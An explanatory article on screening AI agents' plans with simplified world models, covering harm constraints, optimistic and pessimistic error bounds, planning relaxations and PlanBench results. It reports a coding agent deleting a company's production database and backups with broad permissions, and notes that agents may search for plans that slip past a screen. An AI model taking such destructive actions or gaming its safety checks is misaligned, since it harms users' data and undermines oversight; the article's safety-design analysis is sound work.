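# Simplified world models as safety screens for AI agents' plans

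## What does it mean to screen an agent's plan with a simplified world model?

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, calling other programs and clicking through web pages. Most agents are now built around a large language model, and *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems act without a person deciding each step. A safety screen is one way to catch a bad step before the agent takes it. A model predicts what the proposed actions would lead to, and a rule blocks them if the prediction includes a harm that someone has prohibited.

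A plan is a sequence of actions the agent proposes to take, possibly with conditions such as "if the restart fails, go back to the old configuration". *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the plans of language-model agents are essentially linear sequences of actions, which suit a static environment, and that plans should branch on changes in the environment that the agent didn't cause.

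A world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what follows. It can be a page of hand-written rules or a neural network trained on logs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys only learned models, which compress the history of observations and actions into an internal state and then give probabilities for what comes next, including the reward and the safety cost. The survey distinguishes a world model from a policy, which maps a situation to an action, and from a value function, which reduces the expected future to a score without showing the steps in between.

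The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people test actions on a small-scale model of reality in their heads. The modern machine-learning use of the term "world model" comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They trained neural networks to predict what happens next in two video games and credited the concept to a series of papers from 1990 on. By 2026 the term covered much more. Zhang and colleagues sort the field into renderers that generate scenes, simulators that compute how a scene behaves, and planners that choose actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the term to a language model that predicts how a terminal, a web page or a phone screen will respond to an agent.

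A harm constraint is a stated condition that a plan's consequences must not violate. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a "softbot" (a software robot) that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had copied to tape. To prevent this, they proposed a constraint called dont-disturb. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, after each of its steps, every instance of C that held at the start still holds. So an agent told to keep a colleague's files private must not expose any of them, but it need not fix one that was already public. A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's goal, so the agent must refuse if deleting the files is the only way to free the space. A weaker constraint, restore, has to hold only once the plan is finished, and it gives way to the goal if the two conflict.

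A screen is a rule for rejecting a plan or passing it on, based on what a simplified model predicts. A simplified model is a world model that leaves out variables, constraints, outcomes or later steps so that it needs less compute.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a server is running out of disk space, and an administrator tells an agent to free some. The agent plans to compress the logs, delete the folder of old backups and restart the database. Two harm constraints apply: one working backup must remain, and the database may be offline for at most five minutes. The screen's model tracks only files and free space.

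Whether this plan does harm depends on facts it does not contain: whether a backup exists outside the folder, whether that backup would restore, and how long the database takes to start. The list of files shows only whether the backup exists.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with its backups. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider. The agent had assumed that it would affect only a test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the provider required no confirmation, and that the agent's access token had broad permissions although it was meant for a limited function. The backups were on the same storage volume as the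 live data. A world model would have flagged the danger only if it recorded that the backups were on that volume, or that the volume was in production use. A model that listed the backups by name but not by volume would have predicted that they would survive.

### From proposal to verdict

The agent submits its plan before any action runs. The model starts from a simplified description of the present situation, $\hat{s}_0$, and applies the actions one at a time. The predicted situation after the $k$-th action, $a_k$, is $\hat{s}_k = M(\hat{s}_{k-1}, a_k)$, where $M$ is the model. In the running example, the compression shrinks the log files and frees space. The deletion removes everything in the folder and frees more space. The restart changes nothing in the prediction because the model has no variable for whether the database is running.

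Next, a rule compares each predicted situation with the harm constraints, which someone must first translate into the model's vocabulary. "One working backup must remain" becomes something like "at least one backup file is on the disk", since the model has no entry for "working". If the folder held the only backup files, the predicted count drops to zero and the rule fires. If there is another backup file elsewhere, the rule doesn't fire, even if that file is unusable. The five-minute limit can't be expressed in that vocabulary at all. A designer can either treat it as always satisfied, which happens by default if nobody considers it, or reject every plan that contains a restart.

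The screen then gives a verdict, and designs differ in how they reach it. The simplest version is in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a study of learned models in small synthetic environments. It simulates every candidate action for a fixed number of steps (the horizon, three in the experiments), discards any candidate whose predicted path breaks a safety condition at any step, and picks the most promising of the rest. If none remain, the agent defers, meaning that it does not act. Deferral needs testing too. In a quarter of Madapathi's test episodes, no candidate was safe, so deferring was the right answer.

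Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, send the plan back instead. Their screen, for agents that operate a computer, prompts a language model with the state of the screen, the proposed action, the task, recent steps, the current plan and a list of safety policies. The language model describes in words what would happen at once and what might follow later, and names the policies that this would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action may run. If no candidate gets under the threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted risk and a revised plan, and tries again up to a set number of times. (The pseudocode leaves open what happens when the attempts run out.)

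An agent can revise a rejected plan and still reach its goal. When Weld and Etzioni's planner finds that deleting a file would break the tape constraint, it can leave out the deletion, or keep it and add a step that archives the file. The agent can repair the server plan in the same way, by restoring the newest backup on a spare machine to check that it works, copying it somewhere safe, and then deleting the folder. The explanation that makes such repairs possible also reveals what the screen checks for, which matters once an agent starts searching for plans that pass.

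A plan that passes the screen can go through a fuller check before the agent executes it. This could be a detailed simulation, a trial on a copy of the server, or review by a human administrator. The screen then filters out the plainly bad plans, so fewer plans need the slower check.

### Near neighbours of a screen

Agents also use world models to plan, which can look like screening from the outside. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), the agent generates calls to external tools, gets simulated responses, and revises until it has a plan that seems viable, all without executing the real calls. In the web agents of *RLVR-World* (2025), one model proposes several actions, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a third model scores each outcome by how well it serves the task. The agent then takes the action with the best score. This process doesn't penalise harm unless the task description mentions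 it. A screen checks the predicted outcomes for harm, and the agent cannot skip the check. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), by contrast, an agent shut in a room may simulate breaking down the door or crawling through an air vent before it commits to either, but it chooses whether to consult the simulator.

An agent could plan with the same world model that screens its plans, and building one model would be cheaper than building two. But the agent and its screen would then share the same mistakes. If the agent proposes to delete the old backups because its model wrongly lists a newer one, a screen that uses the same model won't catch the error. Wang and colleagues make the general point that a model's usefulness as an evaluator depends on how independent it is of the system it evaluates.

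A filter that reads only text has less information than a screen that uses a world model. It judges whether the command or the agent's stated reasons look dangerous, but a command that deletes a folder of old backups reads the same whether or not another backup exists. Even filters that also see the current state of the machine can miss later effects. Chen and colleagues observed an agent that, while setting up a project, tried to change the Python version of the whole system. This change breaks the package managers and services that depend on the old version, though it looks like a harmless upgrade.

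The boundary is less clear when a language model makes the predictions, as in *SafePred*. The language model is a world model by the definition above, since it takes a situation and an action and returns consequences, but it may not be dependable. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cautions that text prediction can produce plausible continuations without a reliable link between actions and their effects.

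An isolated test run needs no prediction, because the agent carries out the plan on a copy of the server and someone observes what happens, including effects that nobody thought to put in a model. This requires a faithful copy, which is often practical for a single server but may not be for an outside cloud service or a database that other firms write to all day. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) addresses the case where no copy is available and a model has to estimate the environment's response without executing the action.

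Both methods can miss harm if they consider only the terminal's output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change the machine's state without producing informative output. A language world model might correctly predict that deleting the backups will return an empty line, but that prediction would not show the harm. The safety screen has to predict the state that the harm constraints refer to.

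Executing a plan resolves whatever a model leaves uncertain, but only after the action has been taken. PocketOS still had a backup, but it was three months old, so staff rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Why simplify?

People simplify world models partly because accurate ones are hard to build and maintain. Zhang and colleagues point out that an accurate simulation of a factory or a hospital takes substantial specialist work to build, and more to keep current. Language models have a stricter limit, because the full state of a realistic environment may not fit into a prompt. Whoever selects the part that does fit has simplified the model, perhaps without meaning to, and may have left out a fact that matters to the plan's safety.

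A screen must also be fast, because it runs on every proposal. Madapathi's planner considers six candidates three steps deep, so one decision takes eighteen predictions. A small neural network can make these quickly, but starting up a copy of a production system for each one would take a long time. Weld and Etzioni faced a similar problem in 1994. They decided against having the agent prove each action harmless in a general logic of time, because the computation would be intractable, and instead restricted what their constraints could express. The resulting check takes time proportional to the number of an action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. They also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has one predictable result. None of these assumptions holds on an ordinary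 day in the running example, where other programs write to the disk while the agent works and a restart sometimes hangs.

Some actions can't be undone, which is a reason to predict a plan's effects before running it. An agent can decompress logs it has compressed, but it can't recover a deleted backup or undo the minutes a database spent offline. Irreversible actions are only indirectly a reason to predict with a simple model. Any plan may contain one, so the check has to run on every plan and therefore has to use little compute.

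The last reason is that people can read a small model. Wang and colleagues warn that models with a compressed internal state may lose information about hazards, or hold it in a form that is hard to audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a symbolic abstraction alongside their predictive model, so that formal tools can analyse it. If a model tracks files and free space, an administrator needs only a few minutes to list everything it omits. Nobody can make such a list for a large neural network, and without one it is hard to say in which direction the model tends to err.

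*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, allows a world model to be incomplete, with the right level of detail depending on the safety specification and on where the system will be used. But it requires the model to cover every potential effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. The running example's model falls well short of this, because each of its harm constraints refers to things the model leaves out.

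### Two meanings of "optimistic"

Such a model can be optimistic in two ways that are easily confused. It can be optimistic about the task, predicting that the plan will succeed more often or more fully than it will, or about harm, predicting less damage than will occur. Wang and colleagues write that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, which covers both meanings. Madapathi's procedure shows the difference clearly because it tests the goal and the safety condition separately on the same predicted path.

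In the server example, a model is optimistic about the task if it assumes that compression will shrink the logs to a tenth of their size when they are already compressed. The administrator gets less free space than predicted, but no constraint is broken. If the model instead counts every backup file as a working backup, it may predict the free space exactly and still underestimate the harm. A model can also be pessimistic about the task and optimistic about harm. For example, if it wrongly treats the old backups as locked against deletion, it predicts that the plan will free little space and that the backups will survive. From here on, "optimistic" means optimistic about harm unless stated otherwise.

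## What do a rejection and a pass prove?

How much an administrator can trust a screen's verdict depends on whether its model overestimates or underestimates harm. Let $L_W(p)$ be the harm plan $p$ would really do, $L_M(p)$ the harm the model predicts, and $t$ the most harm the administrator will tolerate. A plan is harmful if $L_W(p) > t$, and the screen rejects it if $L_M(p) > t$. In the server example, harm can be the minutes the database is offline, with $t = 5$. For a yes-or-no constraint, such as keeping one working backup, harm is 1 if the plan violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and $t = 0$.

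### Two bounds and their proofs

A model gives an optimistic bound if $L_M(p) \le L_W(p)$ for every plan in a stated class. Every rejection is then correct, because a rejected plan satisfies

$$t < L_M(p) \le L_W(p).$$

A pass proves nothing, because $L_M(p) \le t$ sets no upper limit on $L_W(p)$. If the model predicts two minutes offline, the actual time offline could be two minutes or two days.

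A pessimistic bound, $L_M(p) \ge L_W(p)$, reverses this. Every pass is correct, because a plan that passes satisfies

$$L_W(p) \le L_M(p) \le t.$$

With a pessimistic bound, a rejection proves nothing, because the true harm could be anything from zero up to the prediction. The pessimistic bound rules out false passes but allows any number of false rejections, and an optimistic bound does the reverse.

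A model that predicts zero harm for every plan satisfies the optimistic bound, but its screen is useless because it never rejects anything. The proof guarantees only the direction of the error. How many harmful plans the screen catches depends on how close $L_M$ comes to $L_W$.

The proof also applies only to single plans, and a screen can still improve a batch. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are harmful and a screen with an optimistic bound rejects 15 of those 20. Five of the 85 plans that pass are harmful, so the harmful share has dropped from 20% to about 6%. But the administrator can't calculate this drop without knowing how many harmful plans the screen misses, and the bound doesn't give that number.

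A designer with both an optimistic and a pessimistic model can sort plans into three groups. If every restart takes one minute in the optimistic model and twenty in the pessimistic one, a plan with six restarts takes the database offline for at least six minutes, so it is certainly harmful. A plan with no restarts is certainly harmless, as far as downtime goes. A plan with one restart could take the database offline for anywhere from one to twenty minutes, so only a fuller check can settle whether it is harmful. Planning researchers use bounds on cost in a similar way. The planner in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) keeps bounds on plans whose details it hasn't yet filled in, and it can stop once a fully detailed plan is provably at least as good as every plan left in the queue.

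### Slack

A model may break the optimistic bound by a limited amount. Suppose that $L_M(p) \le L_W(p) + b$ for every plan in the class, where $b$ is the slack. Then $L_W(p) \ge L_M(p) - b$, so a rejection is certain to be correct only if $L_M(p) > t + b$. If the model can overstate downtime by up to two minutes, the true downtime may be four minutes when the model predicts six, and the administrator would accept four. A prediction of eight minutes means the true downtime is at least six, which is too long. The designer can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold from five minutes to seven, but the screen will then miss some harmful plans. For a pessimistic bound with the same slack, a pass is certain to be correct only if $L_M(p) \le t - b$.

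The slack $b$ can grow with the length of the plan. If the model can overstate each restart by thirty seconds, $b$ is thirty seconds for a plan with one restart and five minutes for a plan with ten. The screen could then safely reject the longer plan only if the prediction were above ten minutes.

Slack helps only where harm comes in degrees. With a yes-or-no constraint, either the model never wrongly predicts a violation, so $b = 0$, or it sometimes does, so $b = 1$ and no prediction can exceed $t + b$. Slack must also cover the worst error in the class, so the average error from a set of tests can't be used as $b$.

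### "It fails even in a favourable model"

People often argue informally for an optimistic screen by saying that if a plan does harm even in a model whose assumptions all favor it, it will do harm in the world. This argument is attractive because it allows a very crude model, but it depends on three premises: the bound must hold for this particular plan, the model's definition of harm must match the administrator's, and the agent must execute the plan that the screen tested. Each premise can fail on the server.

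**The bound holds for this plan.** The server's model treats every backup file as a working backup, which favours the plan. But it lists only the files on this server's disk, and that omission can count against the plan. If the model predicts that no backup file will remain, but the company keeps a working copy with a cloud provider, then $L_M = 1$ and $L_W = 0$, and the rejection is false. Whether an omission makes a model optimistic depends on what the designer leaves out. The designer could limit the claim to servers whose backups are all on the local disk, but then someone has to check that this server is one of them.

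Even if a bound holds for almost every plan, a large share of rejections could be false. Suppose the bound fails for 10 of 1,000 plans and the screen rejects 20. All 10 failures could be among those 20, because harmless plans are rejected when their harm is overstated. Half the rejections could then be false, even though the bound fails for only 1% of plans.

**The screen's rule and the original constraint must refer to the same harm.** Suppose the agent proposes to delete the old backups and then write a fresh one. A rule that requires at least one backup file after every step will reject this plan, because the count briefly drops to zero. The rejection is correct if the administrator wants a backup to exist at every moment. If only the end result matters, the screen has correctly predicted something that nobody prohibited. Weld and Etzioni use separate constraints, dont-disturb and restore,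 for these two cases. A translation into the model's vocabulary preserves the guarantee for rejections if every violation of the translated constraint also violates the original one. "Never delete a backup file" fails this test, because deleting one of two identical copies violates it but does no harm.

**A rejection or a pass applies only if the agent executes the plan that the screen tested.** An agent that decides step by step may compress the logs, find that it now has enough space, and skip the planned deletion. The submitted plan was then only a forecast of the agent's behaviour, and the harm in it would not have happened. A pass under a pessimistic bound is limited in the same way, because the proof covers only the submitted plan and not what the agent improvises after an error message. Conditional steps in the plan can also go untested. If the plan includes "if the restart fails,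 go back to the old configuration" and restarts never fail in the model, the screen never tests that branch.

### A plan that breaks down first

Compression needs some temporary space, and the server's disk may be too full to provide it. If so, the compression fails, the agent stops, and the backups survive. But compression always works in the model, so the model predicts that the plan will reach the deletion and the backups will be lost. Again $L_M = 1$ and $L_W = 0$. The model overestimates the harm because it assumes success at a step that would really fail, which lets the plan reach its harmful step.

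The rejection still proves that the plan does harm if it runs to its end. That is often reason enough to reject the plan, since at worst the agent loses one that would have broken down anyway. It isn't always enough, because a plan that breaks down partway can still be useful. If the deletion came last, the earlier steps might have freed the space that the administrator needed.

The conditional claim also doesn't cover harm from the breakdown itself. A restart that stops the database and never brings it back will exceed the five-minute limit even though the plan never finishes. The outcome also depends on what the agent does after a failure. If it ignores the failed compression and moves on to the next command, it still deletes the backups.

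### Reaching a goal and avoiding harm

Some simplified models allow too many outcomes. Suppose the server's model ignores file permissions, so a deletion may succeed or have no effect, when in reality the permissions always block it. The goal is to free space, and the harm is losing the backups. The model allows both, although neither can actually happen. It is therefore optimistic about reaching the goal and pessimistic about avoiding harm, because the extra possibilities include ways to succeed and ways to do damage.

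Let $R_W(p)$ be the set of ways that plan $p$ can run to its end in the world, and $R_M(p)$ the same set in the model. If the model's only errors are to allow too much, then $R_W(p) \subseteq R_M(p)$. Whatever holds for every run in the model therefore holds for every run in the world, but if something holds for only one run in the model, that run may not be possible in the world.

| Statement about the plan | If true in the model | If false in the model |
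|---|---|---|
| Some run reaches the goal | Proves nothing | No run reaches it in the world |
| Every run reaches the goal | Every run reaches it in the world | Proves nothing |
| Some run does harm | Proves nothing | No run does harm in the world |
| Every run does harm | Every run does harm in the world | Proves nothing |

The same model can supply either bound, depending on which run the screen uses to define $L_M(p)$. If $L_M(p)$ is the harm on the worst run, the bound is pessimistic, since the maximum over a larger set of runs can't be lower. If it is the harm on the mildest run, the bound is optimistic, since the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. For example, the one-minute and twenty-minute restarts can both come from one model that allows any restart time in between.

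*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) makes the same switch in defining what an agent can achieve. The cautious version scores a strategy by the lowest utility among its possible outcomes. The other version uses the highest utility instead, which the paper calls "optimistic but unsafe."

If a screen's rejections are to be trusted, it should reject a plan only when every run in the model causes harm. If the model can produce outcomes that couldn't really happen, a single harmful run may be one of them. One harmful run out of ten is still a good reason to worry, so a screen that rejects on a single harmful run is also a sensible design, as long as nobody treats its rejections as proof.

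### Optimistic plans and secure plans

Planning researchers have had names for these two readings for decades. In *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001) defined them for a planner with incomplete knowledge, for which a fact can be true, false or unknown. They define a trajectory as a sequence of permitted changes that starts from a permitted initial state. A plan is optimistic if at least one trajectory carries out its actions and reaches the goal. They chose the word to stress how credulous the definition is, and they warn that executing such a plan does not guarantee success.

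A plan is secure only if every completed trajectory reaches the goal and the next action is executable on every partial trajectory. Without the second condition, a plan that always broke down partway would count as secure, because it would have no completed trajectory that missed the goal.

Suppose the goal for the server is "more free space, and a working backup still on the disk", and there is a second backup outside the folder, but nobody knows whether it would restore. The agent's plan is then optimistic but not secure, because it succeeds if the second backup works and fails if that backup is corrupt.

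Now suppose the screen's model allows too many outcomes. If a plan isn't even optimistic in the model, no run in the world reaches the goal, and the screen can reject the plan with confidence. If a plan is secure in the model, every run that finishes in the world reaches the goal. But the guarantee that the plan will finish doesn't carry over, because an action that is executable in the model may not be executable in the world, as with compression on a full disk.

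Establishing that a plan is secure takes a lot of computation. Eiter and colleagues showed that deciding whether an optimistic plan of a fixed length exists is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check but nobody knows a quick general method of finding one. For secure plans of a fixed length, the same question is two levels higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. Screening is easier because the agent has already found the plan, but a verdict about every run still requires the screen to cover every run, unless each action in the model has only one result.

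Sometimes no secure plan exists. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2000) describes a power plant with one reactor, four heat exchangers and four turbines. Any number of exchangers and turbines can fail at any moment. If all the exchangers or all the turbines have failed, the reactor overheats and the plant cannot recover. No plan can rule this out, so the paper's planner finds no "strong" plan, meaning one that reaches the goal whatever happens.

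Jensen and Veloso's optimistic planner ignores the possibility of further failures. With two exchangers broken and production below demand, it closes off both exchangers and raises production to meet demand. They argue that this is the best available strategy, because it takes the shortest route back to a good state and no other strategy removes the risk. A screen that accepted only secure plans would reject this plan and every other, and the broken exchangers would go on leaking. The rejection would be correct in that the plan might end in disaster, but doing nothing might also end in disaster.

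### An example from PlanBench

In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) present a set of planning problems for language models, built from the kinds of puzzles that planning competitions use. An updated version of the paper reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of 600 problems (34.3%) from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a single hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks.

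To see how badly GPT-4's invalid plans had failed, Valmeekam and colleagues checked its plans again under easier rules. One set of rules ignored anything an action makes false. Another ignored preconditions, so any action could run at any time. The easiest set did both. A plan that fails under any of the easier sets must also fail under the original rules, because every plan that is valid under the original rules is valid under the easier ones. Here the "harm" is failure to reach the goal, and the easier rules give an optimistic bound on it.

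One of the benchmark's sample problems shows which planning errors each relaxation lets through. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the goal is to put orange on red. The shortest solution is to lift yellow off orange, put yellow down, pick up orange and stack it on red.

A plan that omits putting yellow down fails under the original rules because the hand is full. It works if actions never make anything false, because the hand then still counts as empty. A plan that picks up orange without first removing yellow fails even under that relaxation, because yellow is still on top, but it works if preconditions are ignored. With both relaxations, a plan can fail only if some part of the goal was false at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. In this problem, that means the plan never stacks orange on red.

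GPT-4 still failed many problems under the easiest rules. These failures are about as conclusive as a rejection can be. The rules were relaxed in a way that ensures a plan that fails under them also fails under the full rules, the goal is identical in both versions, and a program checks the same list of actions each time. The only remaining doubt comes from extracting the actions from GPT-4's plans, which were written in English. A program did this, and the researchers counted a plan as wrong if the extraction failed.

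The result no longer describes what language models can do. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 99.1% of the paper's Blocksworld problems, though these may not be PlanBench's own. It scored 43.3% on Mystery, a version that gives the actions arbitrary names to hide their meaning. GPT-4 had scored 4.3% on PlanBench's version with misleading names.

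Newer results on PlanBench vary more. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues ran recent models on four PlanBench problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Without outside tools, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 96.8% and 99.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored between 7.3% and 49.3%.

GPT-5.4's low scores should be treated with some caution. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four problem sets, far above GPT-5.4, which suggests that something besides planning ability affected the results. A language model graded the answers, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for a problem set differed by six to ten percentage points. Each run also covered only 50 problems. When GPT-5.4 instead wrote a formal description of the problem and left the search to a conventional planner, it scored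 at least 90% on every set.

PlanBench is also easy by current standards. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems at the level of a 2023 planning competition, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every answer with a validation program.

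Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 planning problems, against 234 for the best of three conventional planners. GPT-5 solved 205, and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. A planner this capable presumably seldom omits the one action that produces the goal. If so, a screen as loose as PlanBench's easiest rules would reject very few of its plans and would pass most of those that fail for subtler reasons.

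## How can a model be simplified so that the direction of its errors is known?

To establish an optimistic bound, a designer has to argue from what the simplification leaves out, because comparing predictions with the truth for every plan would require the computation that the simplified model is meant to avoid. The argument is easiest in a notation that planning researchers have long used, in which a situation is a set of facts, and an action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run), facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. On the server, the action "delete the backup folder" has the precondition "the agent has permission to write to the folder", and it deletes the fact "a backup exists".

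A modeler needs to derive the direction of each simplification's errors separately for goals and for harms, because a simplification that makes a goal look easier to reach may also make a harm look easier to reach. *BURNS* (2025), a paper on computing which states a system can reach, separates reach properties, which require the system to enter a goal set, from avoid properties, which require it to stay out of an unsafe set.

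### Ignoring what actions delete

Delete relaxation keeps the preconditions and the additions and drops the deletions, so facts only accumulate. Let $s_k$ be the facts that hold in the world after step $k$, and $s_k^+$ the facts that hold in the relaxed model. Both start from the same situation. Suppose every real fact is also in the model after step $k-1$. If the next action can run in the world, it can run in the model. It adds the same facts in both, and the model removes nothing. So after every step

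$$s_k \subseteq s_k^+.$$

If the goal is a set of facts that must be present, the model is optimistic about it, because any plan that achieves the goal in the world also achieves it in the model. For harm, the direction depends on how the designer writes the constraint. If the harm is the presence of a fact, such as "the customer file is public", the model is pessimistic. It predicts the harm whenever it really occurs, and keeps predicting it even after the agent makes the file private again. If the harm is the absence of a fact, such as "a backup exists", the model can never predict that a plan will cause it. This satisfies the optimistic bound only trivially, as would a model that predicted zero harm for every plan.

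In the running example, the relaxed model can't represent the old backups disappearing, so the screen passes the deletion. The designer can fix this by making "no backup exists" a separate fact that the deletion adds. The relaxed model keeps additions, so it now predicts the loss.

The fix also reverses the bound. Suppose the agent repairs its plan by copying the newest backup to another machine before deleting the folder. Deleting the folder should now add the fact "no backup exists" only if there is no copy elsewhere, so the model needs "no copy elsewhere" as a fact too. In the world, copying the backup makes that fact false, but the relaxed model ignores every effect that makes a fact false. It therefore still predicts that deleting the folder will leave no backup, and the screen rejects a harmless plan.

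A delete-relaxed model can still be trusted when it rejects a plan for lacking a required fact, if that fact was missing at the start. Suppose a constraint requires that someone has tested a restore by the end of the plan. If no test is on record and no step in the plan runs one, the fact is missing even in a model where nothing ever becomes false. PlanBench's easiest rules rejected plans for the same reason.

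The proof also assumes that no precondition requires a fact to be absent. For example, the database might restart only when there is no lock file. If an earlier step removes the lock file, the relaxed model leaves it in place, so the restart fails in the model but not in the world. Designers avoid this by also writing "no lock file" as a separate fact.

### Dropping preconditions

Dropping preconditions doesn't change the model's predictions for a plan whose steps can all run, because each step still has the same effects in the same order. The predictions differ only for plans with a step that can't run. If a plan counts as successful only when every step runs, the simplified model is therefore optimistic about the goal.

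When a model leaves out preconditions, whether it overstates or understates harm depends on what the agent does after a step fails. If the agent stops at once, as when the compression fails on a full disk, the real run is only the beginning of the modelled one. The model then does not understate harm, provided that harm counts even if a later step repairs it, and leaving aside harm caused by the failure itself. If the agent carries on, the model can err in either direction. It assumes that every step succeeds, so it can overstate harm by including a deletion that was really blocked, or miss harm by including a repair that really failed.

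In the repaired server plan, the agent tries to copy the newest backup to another machine before deleting the folder. The other machine is full, so the copy fails, but the agent ignores the error message and deletes the folder anyway. The model has no precondition about space on the other machine, so it predicts that a copy survives. A designer who simplifies a model by dropping preconditions should therefore keep them on every step meant to prevent or undo harm.

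A designer can also weaken a precondition without dropping it. *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) does this for actions with an adjustable amount, such as how many litres to pour. Where a precondition requires a quantity to exceed an amount the planner chooses, the simplified version requires it to exceed only the smallest possible amount. The paper also replaces each numerical effect with its two extremes. For example, if an action adds $2u_1 + u_2$ to a quantity, where $u_1$ can be anything from 0 to 4 and $u_2$ anything from 3 to 5, the simplified problem has one version of the action that adds 3 and another that adds 13.

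Aso-Mollar and colleagues prove that if the original problem has a solution, the relaxed problem does too, so a planner can safely abandon any situation from which even the relaxed problem has no solution. This guarantee concerns whether any plan exists, but a screen has to assess a particular plan, and the relaxed problem may be solvable only by steps that differ from that plan's. The extremes are still useful for bounding quantities the agent doesn't control, as with the one-minute and twenty-minute restarts.

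### Merging states

When a model drops a fact, situations that differ only in that fact become one. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2015), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, work out how to do this without losing any real outcome. If an action's effect depends on the dropped fact, the simplified model allows both for the effect happening and for it not happening. The simplified model then includes every outcome that is possible in the detailed model, plus some that aren't.

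Their example is a robot that picks up a block and places it somewhere else. In the detailed model, the placing works because the block is in the gripper. A simplified model that drops this fact can't distinguish a robot holding the block from one with an empty hand, so it predicts that placing the block may move it or may do nothing, even directly after a successful pickup. No plan in this model is certain to move the block, although the real robot moves it every time.

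A model of this kind errs only by allowing behavior that the real system cannot produce, so its mildest run gives an optimistic bound on the real outcome and its worst run gives a pessimistic one. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) use the pessimistic bound for neural networks that control physical systems. They compute a set that contains every state the system could reach, which guarantees that the system never leaves the set.

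The bounds can be very loose. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that empties a dishwasher, with a model that leaves out the exact positions of the dishes and the path of the arm. To cover every real outcome, the model would have to allow for every way the arm could scatter broken crockery across the kitchen each time it moves. Every plan would then have a disastrous worst case and a harmless best case, so neither bound would help the screen distinguish safe plans from dangerous ones.

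Some merging introduces no errors. Srivastava and colleagues prove that if an action has one result in the detailed model, and the dropped fact appears in no precondition or condition on an effect, then the action also has exactly one result in the simplified model, and that result is correct whatever happened before. For a screen, the dropped fact must also be absent from the harm constraints. A server model can leave out each log file's creation date if no action tests the date and no constraint mentions it. A program could check this condition by reading the action descriptions.

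Many designers use a cruder simplification and let one member of a merged group stand for the whole group. The model in the running example does this when it treats every backup file as a working one. The direction of the error then depends on which member the designer chose and on what the plan does next. For example, a model that assumes the disk is full can miss a harm, even though a full disk seems like the worse case, because the full disk can stop the plan before its harmful step.

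### Cutting the horizon

A model with a short horizon predicts the first few steps and ignores the rest. Suppose step $i$ does harm $h_i \ge 0$ and harm adds up over the plan. If the model covers $k$ of the $n$ steps, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i,$$

so the model is optimistic about harm. The same holds for a dont-disturb constraint, which a plan violates for good the moment it breaks it. With a horizon of three steps, as in Madapathi's experiments, a screen would miss a deletion at step four.

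A short horizon makes the model optimistic about harm but pessimistic about any goal that counts as soon as the agent reaches it, because the model can only miss successes. This is a problem if the agent also uses the model for planning, since the agent will prefer plans that succeed early and cause harm late.

If a model stops before the plan ends, the direction of its errors is unknown for constraints that apply only to the final state. For example, suppose it must be possible to restore the system from a backup when the plan ends. The agent may delete the old backups at step three and write a new one at step four. A model that stops after step three predicts a violation, even though the full plan satisfies the constraint. Some designers add an estimate of what happens after the cutoff, and the direction of the errors then depends on that estimate.

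### Keeping only the likeliest outcome

If a restart can go well or badly, a model can keep only the most likely result. The direction of its error then depends on how the designer defines "true harm", since the same plan can do different amounts of harm each time it runs. If true harm means the worst that could happen, the most likely outcome is always an optimistic bound, because no run can do more harm than the worst one. If it means the average harm or the harm that actually occurs, the model's estimate can be too high or too low.

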